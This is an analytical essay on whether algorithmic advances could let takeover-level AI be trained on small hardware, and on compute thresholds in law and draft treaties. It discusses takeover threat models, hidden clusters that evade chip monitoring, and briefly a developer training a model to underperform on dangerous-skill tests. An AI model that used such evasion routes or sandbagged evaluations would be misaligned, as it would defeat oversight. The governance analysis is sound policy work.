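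Two kinds of result from 2026 are relevant here. According to METR, leading models can already complete tasks that would take people many hours, and its current tests can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Models have also become better very quickly at working out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026) reported that the best model scored about 0.5%. Its "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

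Neither result refutes Byrnes. His test is whether an AI can found a company and build it over years with no human help. Sixteen hours is less than a hundredth of a working year, so the task length would have to double about seven more times to reach one year. The ARC games are also far shorter than any business project. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suspects that models do well on tests like METR's because the tasks need little long-term context. The commenter also suspects that people notice and correct their mistakes over a long project, while a model keeps making errors at the same rate.

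But the results count somewhat against his view. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is a small version of the skill he says language models lack, and they went from having almost none of that ability to having most of it in six months. Somebody who was 90% sure in 2025 that language models would never run long projects unaided should be less sure now.

A related objection is that language models will discover the new paradigm themselves in the course of AI-driven research. Byrnes expects them to help about as much as search engines and programming tools do, but he doesn't much care if he is wrong, because the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous. Who makes the discovery does matter for a hardware estimate, though. If it takes millions of hours of research by language models, the companies with the most chips will probably make it first, and they may know about it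 for some time before anyone with ten H100s does. They would have no such advantage if a person could work out the idea at a whiteboard.

### Whether the algorithm is simple

Byrnes says that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on this claim. A commenter replies that evolution can build something complicated only through steps that are each useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore combine 20 separate inventions, and the genome has plenty of room for them. Researchers who had found only a few of them would have a weak or very expensive AGI and years of work left.

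Byrnes agrees that a partial version would work worse than a complete one. But he thinks it would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it would impress nobody until the work was nearly finished. Another reader compares this to copying a modern steam engine part by part. The engine's inventors had a working machine at every stage, but the copy may not run until the last part is added. The reader also suggests that rat brains may already use all the important ideas, and that evolution needed the rest of the time to supply a larger brain with blood.

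Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a more serious problem for the hardware claim. He notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing one took years of research. He expects the first version of any new paradigm to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts. At that stage only a large cluster could train it. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make an early version useful by combining it with language models or training it on huge amounts of human text.

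Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. Byrnes thinks she would learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations. Greenblatt answers that people learn a lot from each other, whether or not this is called imitation, and that developers only need some way to use human data.

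They also disagree about how long an AI would take to pass through the human range. Byrnes draws an analogy with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Making it as good as a skilled person was hard, but making it far better took little more than extra training. From the training curve of a closely related Go program, Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled play to well beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computation. If the same ratio applied to Byrnes's figure of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for human level, a strongly superhuman AI would need roughly 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still a small training run by industry standards, but it would take ten H100s between one and twelve years.

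Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that a small team with hardware equivalent to fewer than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress, or perhaps 400 times as much effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. He stresses that the 3% is a rough personal judgement, but his argument about early versions is stronger than Byrnes's reply. New methods are usually inefficient at first, so somebody with 100,000 chips can use an early version that is too wasteful to be useful to somebody with ten. Byrnes's best answer is that training would take so little compute that researchers would do most of the efficiency work on toy problems before anybody with a large cluster noticed.

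### How large past jumps were

The switch from LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer is the largest jump in efficiency in the history of language models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at the scale of 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computation as a Transformer. Earlier estimates they cite are 60 times and 20–50 times.

So one new idea can cut the computation required by nearly two orders of magnitude, but Byrnes expects much more. His algorithm would have to use a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and also do things that GPT-4 couldn't. The Transformer is also an imperfect precedent because its advantage is much smaller in small runs, which is where an algorithm for ten H100s would have to show its advantage. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3. Training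 it took about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on faster chips, but the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

Byrnes reads this history differently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm have brought only about a tenfold gain since the Transformer. He counts better data, longer context and reasoning separately. He concludes that researchers get close to the limits of an idea soon after they have it. If he is right, a brain-like algorithm would need little further work once somebody had found its core.

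One commenter says Byrnes overlooks too much. DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot have published more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, and one of them, a new optimiser called Muon, may alone halve the computation needed for training. The commenter also shows that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two public families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computation. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as many books, and that better data could explain the whole difference.

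Neither can prove the point from public information. Even if Byrnes is right about language models, this is one case, and it supports only his claim that the final stage would be quick. It doesn't make a thousandfold drop more likely.

### Tiny models that solve puzzles

The most striking recent results with little hardware come from two sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but for years AI systems failed almost all of them.

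*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with only 27 million parameters, reached 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) did better with a simpler model, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters in two layers. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

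*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, explains how it works. The model starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times with the same small network. Reusing the network lets the model do a lot of computation per puzzle with few parameters. CompressARC, an even smaller model, looks for the shortest description that explains a puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 20–34% with 76,000 parameters.

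These models are extremely narrow. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure for recursive models. Before the test, the model trains on the example pairs from the same puzzles it will face, with each puzzle expanded into 1,000 variants by changes such as swapping colours, rotating the grid or shifting it. During the test it gets only the new grid and a code it has learned for that puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. Its entire vocabulary is ten colours and two special symbols. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), the model's reported performance also depends on heavy use of such variants.

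Even with training at test time, small models may learn the puzzles they have seen much better than the general skill of solving new ones. In *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (Talley, Adekunle and colleagues, 2026), a small language model scored 96.1% on the training puzzles and 21.7% on the evaluation puzzles.

Large language models have since overtaken the tiny ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for that model, which can also write software and answer questions about law. Like chess programs, the tiny models are good evidence that a particular kind of reasoning can need far less hardware than language models use for it, but they are little evidence that general intelligence can. Showing that would require a single small model that could handle many unrelated problems, including ones it had never trained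 on.

### Learning from little data

A person needs far less experience than current AI to reach a given level of skill. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. An artificial version of the brain's learning algorithm might therefore need very little computation too.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, argues that most of this gap has ordinary explanations. One is that people start with prior knowledge. In a 2018 experiment it describes, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised the ladders, enemies and other objects, finishing it took more than 20 minutes. The disguises hardly affected a curiosity-driven learning program, because it had no prior knowledge of what a ladder was. A child's 100 million words also come with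 years of sight, sound and touch. The essay estimates that by age 12, a child has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes alone as a leading text collection contains.

Byrnes replies that people who are born blind, or are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everybody else, so this sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. This is a strong reply to the point about vision, but it doesn't affect the point about prior knowledge, since blind people also have years of experience with objects and other people.

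Experiments show that AI can learn from much less data than language models do:

- EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human level, and it beat the human score on 15 of them. On games that require long exploration it failed badly, with 100 points against a person's 70,000 in one case.
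- Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without ever playing the real game. It practised inside its own simulation and outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.
- One team trained a language model briefly on patterns from simple artificial grid worlds before showing it any text. It then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation.
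- Another team used a model to write new documents based on pairs of related ones in its own training collection. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real data would have given.

Most of these methods save data by using more computation. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 simulate many possible futures for each real experience, and generating extra documents takes a lot of processing. Only the grid-world training clearly saved both, and its gain was ordinary. The essay concludes, without showing a calculation, that training an AGI would probably take more than 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming card, although running one might take less. A thousand of those cards have about the same peak speed as 80 H100s, so if the low end of this estimate were right, the training cluster would still be small enough to hide.

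Byrnes says data efficiency was never his main argument, since he based his figure on the brain's computation. He also thinks replaying experience isn't a fair comparison. If AlphaZero played 100 real games and simulated another 40 million, the simulated games would still matter for understanding how it learns. People usually aren't taking in anything new while they replay a memory, so the brain can't have done nearly as much extra practice on top of its real experience.

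The size of the brain might explain part of the gap, because larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. But a commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2* calculates from the Chinchilla scaling law that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten, while the gap is a factor of between 1,000 and a million. If that is right, something other than size must account for most of the gap, perhaps prior knowledge or a better algorithm. Byrnes concedes that the brain could in principle be something like a gigantic language model, with 100 trillion parameters, but he thinks its wiring and constant learning make this unlikely.

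*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, proposes getting human-like learning from existing network architectures by training very large networks with unusually big corrections at each step. In theory, such a network would perform badly until late in training and then settle on a solution that generalises well, using little data and computation. If this worked, it could greatly reduce the computation needed, but it is a hypothesis that has not been demonstrated.

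### Who is working on alternatives

Large companies pay for much of this research. Jolicoeur-Martineau works at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, and Google DeepMind produced Dreamer 4. A start-up, Sapient Intelligence, built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Their results so far are on video games and puzzles, including mazes and Sudoku.

Self-driving cars are the main commercial use of learned simulations. Waymo bases its simulator on Genie 3, a DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds, and trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles. Its cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver. This is an impressive result for an alternative to language models, but the software needed far more experience than a teenager, who can learn to drive in a few dozen hours.

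Byrnes uses the same example in his reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He says no existing algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one could, car companies would already have used it, because that would be much easier than what they do now. The essay's author answers that such a system would probably be too big for a car's computer. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience. That would narrow the gap a great deal, but two years is still hundreds of times longer than 30 hours.

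None of these groups has published a system that learns a broad range of skills with less computation than a language model. Most of them are adding simulation and planning to neural networks they train in the usual way, which fits the essay's prediction rather than Byrnes's.

### What would change the odds

On present evidence, a sudden thousandfold drop is possible but not likely in any particular year. The clearest result that would make it more likely is one small model that learned several unrelated skills from scratch with less than 10²² FLOP and matched language models that had used far more. A new method with a large advantage in small runs would also make it more likely, especially if independent researchers could reproduce the advantage on a second kind of task. So would a program that passed Byrnes's driving test, or a simulation of the cortex that did something commercially useful.

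A far cheaper kind of AI would seem less likely if language models began to run year-long projects without help, since Byrnes's main reason for expecting a new paradigm is that they can't. It would also seem less likely if developers added planning and continual learning to language models and training costs kept rising. A cheaper algorithm might still exist in either case, but the first takeover-level AI would probably come from a large cluster.

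A lack of impressive small models is weaker evidence against a far cheaper kind of AI than it seems. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to look like an obscure research topic until two years or less before superintelligence. He compares it to probabilistic programming, which has a few enthusiasts and some niche uses but which most AI researchers ignore. If he is right, the first small model to do something that language models can't might come only months before a dangerous one.

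## Setting a compute limit when the dangerous level is unknown

Nobody knows whether a takeover-level AI will take a thousand times less computation than today's largest models or a thousand times more. Lawmakers have had to set thresholds anyway, and so far exceeding one only triggers extra reports, tests and precautions. Several draft plans would ban training above a limit, but their limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

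### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Training FLOP | What happens above the threshold | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; large companies also publish a safety plan | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
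| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Export controls on the weights of closed models | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

None of these rules bans a model for its size. Under the EU's act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The count includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law, and it can impose the same duties on a model below it that is just as capable.

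*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the EU and American thresholds with the models of the time. The EU threshold was low enough to include the largest existing models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute and higher than that of any known model, so it would apply only to the next generation. Neither threshold is based on an estimate of the compute a takeover would require.

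A reader of MIRI's post on its own thresholds suggested that politicians had chosen what was feasible rather than what a safety analysis supported, and MIRI broadly agreed in its reply. This is a little harsh, because the size of existing models is a sensible starting point for a rule that asks developers to look harder at anything new. But a threshold based on existing models doesn't establish that a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is safe or that one at 2 × 10²⁵ is dangerous. Grok 4's training used about 50 times the EU's threshold.

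The revoked order's lower limit for biology was based more closely on risk, since specialised models can be dangerous with far less computation. But it would have been hard to apply, because an inspector can't easily verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and the order didn't specify how to treat models with mixed data.

### How many models the thresholds will catch

A fixed threshold applies to more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many in three steps:

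1. They assume that the world's computation for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year.
2. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
3. They divide the training share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took roughly 90% of it.

The table gives their median for the total number of models above each threshold, with the 90% interval in brackets.

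| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on data from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. The test is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their medians are probably too low because their database includes only well-known models. On the other hand, they count some models that will never be sold in Europe or America and so won't fall under the rules there.

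Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far would catch about 15 models a year, almost unchanged through 2028, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the rule would release a model from supervision once other developers had trained much larger ones, even though the model was still as dangerous as before. This is a serious defect for takeover risk, where absolute capability matters most.

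### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, makes the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that how computation relates to risk is highly uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to track. Better data, better algorithms, further training and longer thinking can all add abilities that aren't reflected in the original compute count, and developers have no agreed way to count compute.

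Plenty of evidence suggests that training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. The Institute for Law and AI's article reports that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. It also describes MegaSyn, a drug-design program. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, some of them predicted to be at least as deadly as known chemical agents. New abilities can also seem to arrive suddenly. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. Even if they are right, the ability to break into a computer could still appear suddenly, because only complete success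 counts there.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). As Kumar and Manning summarise their argument, compute is a good initial filter. It picks out the models that deserve scrutiny, and other methods then establish how dangerous those models are. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and explains why regulators shouldn't rely on capability tests alone:

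- A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but can test a model only once it exists.
- Tests can show that a model has an ability, but can hardly prove that it lacks one.
- Evaluators have no standard tests, so two of them can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.
- A developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills.

Hooker's criticism and this defence are mostly compatible. Some mistakes are tolerable when a compute limit only determines who has to write a report, especially where a regulator can add a model that the limit missed. But missing a model capable of takeover is too dangerous, because the developer may lose control before anyone examines it. A ban depends even more on setting the limit correctly, because a limit that is too high leaves the dangerous run legal.

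### Limits meant to prevent superintelligence

Drafters of international agreements have proposed very different limits. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, use 10²⁷, as does *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten compare these proposals with MIRI's draft treaty:

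| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training from | Rules on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Oversight from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

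Other authors would let a single international laboratory exceed the compute limit they set for everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge in which only a joint laboratory may train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until adequate safety measures exist. In another plan, by Miotti and Wasil, only the joint laboratory may train models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

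MIRI explains its choice of numbers in more detail than the others do, and its *Summary* (2026) of the treaty keeps the same numbers. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many FLOP are too many. It compares governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should therefore brake hard.

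MIRI has several reasons for setting the limit at 10²⁴ operations. Models trained with about that much computation don't seem dangerous with 2025 algorithms. The treaty would take perhaps one or two years to come into force, and if algorithms improve 3× a year, a run of that size would by then be as effective as one three to nine times larger using 2025 algorithms. MIRI also thinks the largest current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research.

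The lower threshold in MIRI's treaty, 10²² FLOP, is meant to leave hobbyists alone while letting inspectors see medium-sized projects. Between that threshold and the higher one, where the ban begins, developers would have to hand over their code and data in advance and use only approved methods. Inspectors could halt a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

A third limit applies to existing models. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty would let people continue to run these models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train one further. Without this rule, a developer could start from a model far above the limit and improve it with another 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

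MIRI acknowledges that the scheme is a gamble. MIRI has to hope that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough for a superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins. It also has to hope that 10²² FLOP isn't enough with any method someone later discovers illegally, because inspectors won't see runs below that level.

Grok 4 gives some idea of the safety margin in MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, because its training used 500 times that much computation and it isn't a takeover-level AI. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, a training run at the limit could match Grok 4 after 5.7 years. At 10× a year, it would take 2.7 years. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has already matched Grok 4's benchmark score with about a 130th of the computation. If that score is a fair measure of capability, the margin had shrunk to a factor of about four before the end of 2025. MIRI's limit is strict compared with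 current practice, but it isn't obviously too strict for its purpose.

### Whether sixteen chips are too slow

The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so it matters how long such a cluster would take to perform a forbidden run. MIRI says 730 days, which it calls "unprecedentedly long" and possibly long enough for someone to notice. Scher and colleagues describe the speed they assume as realistic but optimistic. Other assumptions give longer times:

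| Speed of the 16 H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 50% of 8-bit peak (MIRI) | 2 years |
| 40% of 8-bit peak | 2.5 years |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 5 years |
| A third of 16-bit peak (DeepSeek-V3's rate) | 6 years |

MIRI's figure is therefore close to the fastest that a skilled team could manage on these chips. Some newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice their 8-bit speed. If developers learned to do a whole training run with 4-bit numbers, a cluster of the permitted size could finish it in about a year.

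Memory would not prevent the run. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. The treaty also requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, even if it is slow. This affects gaming cards most. Fifty-four 24 GB cards would exceed the memory limit, although together they have less than a third of the speed of 16 H100s.

Hidden clusters that exceed the limit are a bigger problem. On MIRI's assumptions, the 100 H100s that fit in one shipping container could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. It chose the training limits mainly for safety and gave less weight to whether anyone could enforce them.

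### Aguirre's limits on training and speed

In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) suggests that 10²⁵ FLOP of training may mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. He bases this on GPT-4, which took about that much computation to train and which he considers roughly as good as a typical person at many intellectual tasks. He adds that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, which happens to match common estimates of the brain's speed.

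The first number has not worked as a boundary, since developers have far exceeded it without producing a generally superhuman AI. The second appears to rest on an error. Aguirre cites a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4 and multiplies it by 7 tokens per second. By the inference formula, 560 trillion FLOP per token would mean 280 trillion active parameters. GPT-4's whole training budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then have been enough for only 12 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 trained on. If the correct figure is 560 billion, GPT-4 trained on a plausible 12 trillion tokens, and one copy needs only about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

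The later proposal in Keep the Future Human allows a hundred times more training compute, 10²⁷ FLOP, but also bans running any AI at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. MIRI's treaty has no comparable limit on running a model. A speed limit also restricts how many copies of an AI can work together, which a training limit doesn't.

At 16-bit peak speed, 100,000 H100s together perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is enough for 100,000 human-equivalents by Carlsmith's estimate and a million by Karnofsky's. It is also enough to run 25 million copies of something like GPT-4, at 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s each. Cannell's critic estimated that a takeover would need 10 million human-equivalents or far fewer, so a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s isn't clearly low enough.

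Aguirre's method of counting is better than most. He counts every computation that could have affected a model's output. A distilled model's total therefore includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so a developer can't get under the limit by training a small model on a large one's answers. He applies the same principle to speed, counting copies as one system only if they exchange results. An inspector would have to find out whether they do, which could be difficult.

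His scheme also uses criteria other than compute. An AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent needs official approval before training, even if it uses far less than 10²⁷ FLOP. The compute limits are a final barrier that applies however safe the developer claims the model is.

### A worked choice

Suppose that governments want one worldwide limit for the next few years. The dangerous level is the smallest amount of computation with which anyone could train a takeover-level AI in that time. The estimates fall into three rough groups, to which this example gives invented weights:

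- **High (50%):** language models or their successors need between 10²⁷ and 10³¹ FLOP.
- **Middle (40%):** steady progress brings the requirement to between 10²³ and 10²⁸ FLOP.
- **Very low (10%):** somebody finds a brain-like algorithm that needs between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Within each group, every order of magnitude is equally likely. The middle group covers five orders of magnitude, three of them below 10²⁶, so it adds 40% × 3/5 = 24% to the chance that the dangerous level is below 10²⁶. The very low group adds its whole 10%, for a total of 34%. The last column gives the cost of a run at each limit, using the October 2026 rental price.

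| Limit | Chance that the dangerous level is below it | What a ban would stop | Cost of a run at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 34% | New models from the richest companies | $190 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18% | New models anywhere near the frontier, including many open ones | $1.9 million |
| 10²² FLOP | 5% | Most new general-purpose language models, including those of universities and small firms | $19,000 |

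A low dangerous level leads to harm only if somebody trains the AI. If the chance of that is one in four, lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ removes (34 − 18) ÷ 4 = 4 percentage points of takeover risk. That is a large reduction when the outcome is the loss of human control, and achieving it would require only a few hundred organisations to give up large training runs. Lowering the limit again to 10²² removes about 3 more points in theory, but it would outlaw a lot of harmless research and be easy to evade, since a cluster of 16 H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

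The weight on the very low group has little effect on the case for the highest limit. If that weight falls from 10% to 1% and the middle group gets the difference, the chance that the dangerous level is below 10²² drops from 5% to 0.5%, but the chance that it is below 10²⁶ drops only from 34% to 30%. Someone who thinks Byrnes is almost certainly wrong therefore still has a reason to want a limit below 10²⁶, but hardly any reason to want one at 10²².

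A strict limit is no use if governments reject it. If developers would otherwise reach every level in the table's three groups, a limit of 10²⁶ prevents the dangerous run in 66% of cases and a limit of 10²⁴ in 82%. The looser limit is then the better proposal if governments are at least a quarter more likely to adopt it. If the high group's levels are out of everyone's reach anyway, the limits prevent a dangerous run in only 16% and 32% of cases, and governments would have to be twice as likely to adopt the looser one. MIRI's argument for caution is sound on safety, but the choice of limit also depends on what governments are likely to adopt.

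The chance that the dangerous level is below 10²⁴ also grows with time. Two years of progress at 3× a year would move the middle group down by about one order of magnitude and raise that chance from 18% to 26%. Any fixed limit therefore needs a procedure for lowering it. MIRI would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that.

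Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts maintain a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than any earlier model. This is more practical than lowering the limit automatically each year, because nobody agrees on how fast the computation needed for a given capability is falling. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP set in 2023 would have fallen to about 4 × 10²³ by 2026 if divided by 3 each year, and to about 5 × 10¹⁹ if divided by 60 each year.

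### When the dangerous level is too low to police

One commenter on MIRI's post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence. The 27-hour figure is right for a chip running at full 16-bit speed, and renting the chip for that long would cost about $74. An RTX 4090 could do the same work in two weeks. The commenter concludes that enforcing a limit at that level would be very impractical, so a plan should not depend on it.

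This is good advice, and it also simplifies the choice of a limit. If the dangerous level is 10²⁰ FLOP, neither a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP nor one on runs above 10²⁶ would prevent the dangerous run, so that possibility is no reason to prefer one limit to the other. It is also no reason to reject both, since either could still help if the dangerous level is higher.

A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can't stop someone from using an algorithm that needs only 10²⁰, but nobody is known to have such an algorithm yet. MIRI would therefore restrict the research that might discover one. By MIRI's reasoning, this restriction is at least as important as the training limit. It is also far harder to define, because it would forbid an idea that someone could potentially test on one rented chip.

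## What chip controls can do as the requirement falls

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict both large training runs and the research that could make small ones dangerous. How long such rules stay useful depends on how far the requirement falls. They would probably fail in stages, because a dangerous run small enough to be legal may still be easy to find, and one too small for inspectors to find may still be far too big for a gaming computer.

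The table assumes limits like MIRI's, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and inspections of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. It also assumes chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed.

| Stage | FLOP needed to train a dangerous model | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below the legal limit | Less than 10²⁴ | The law allows the run, even in an inspected data centre |
| Small clusters | About 2 × 10²³ or less | Sixteen H100s can finish the run in a year without inspection |
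| Consumer hardware | About 10²¹ or less | One RTX 4090 can finish the run in a year, if its memory is big enough |
| The model already exists | Any amount | A few chips can run the model, so limits on training come too late |

Once a training run becomes legal, the requirement has to fall by only another factor of five for the run to fit on sixteen H100s. That takes about a year and a half if the requirement falls by 3× a year, and eight months if it falls by 10×. Fitting the run on one gaming card requires a further 200-fold fall, which takes nearly five years at 3× a year. The situation in the last row can arise at any time. If a company trains a dangerous model with 10²⁸ FLOP and a thief copies the weights, governments have to control who runs the model, even though hardly anyone else could have trained it.

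### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new paradigms and longer reasoning; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of an AI that can operate without people |
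| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the US and China |
| Reversible | Methods of defeating chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Everything in the top row is knowledge or software. A government can strengthen weak enforcement later, but it can't make researchers forget an algorithm. The losses also make each other worse, because an efficient new method is more dangerous if governments have already lost track of many chips.

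Barnett sees no clear point at which it becomes too late to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He therefore wants governments to prepare now. They could find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computation instead of owning chips. These steps would cost little compared with a halt and would let AI development continue. But they don't cover gaming cards, so they help only while a dangerous run needs AI chips.

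### Lowering the limits

If a dangerous run falls below the legal limit, governments can lower the limit. This works as long as the run still needs a cluster that inspectors visit. Once the run fits on a small cluster, a lower limit doesn't help inspectors find the machines. Lowering the limit also stops harmless projects of the same size, and each reduction affects more of them.

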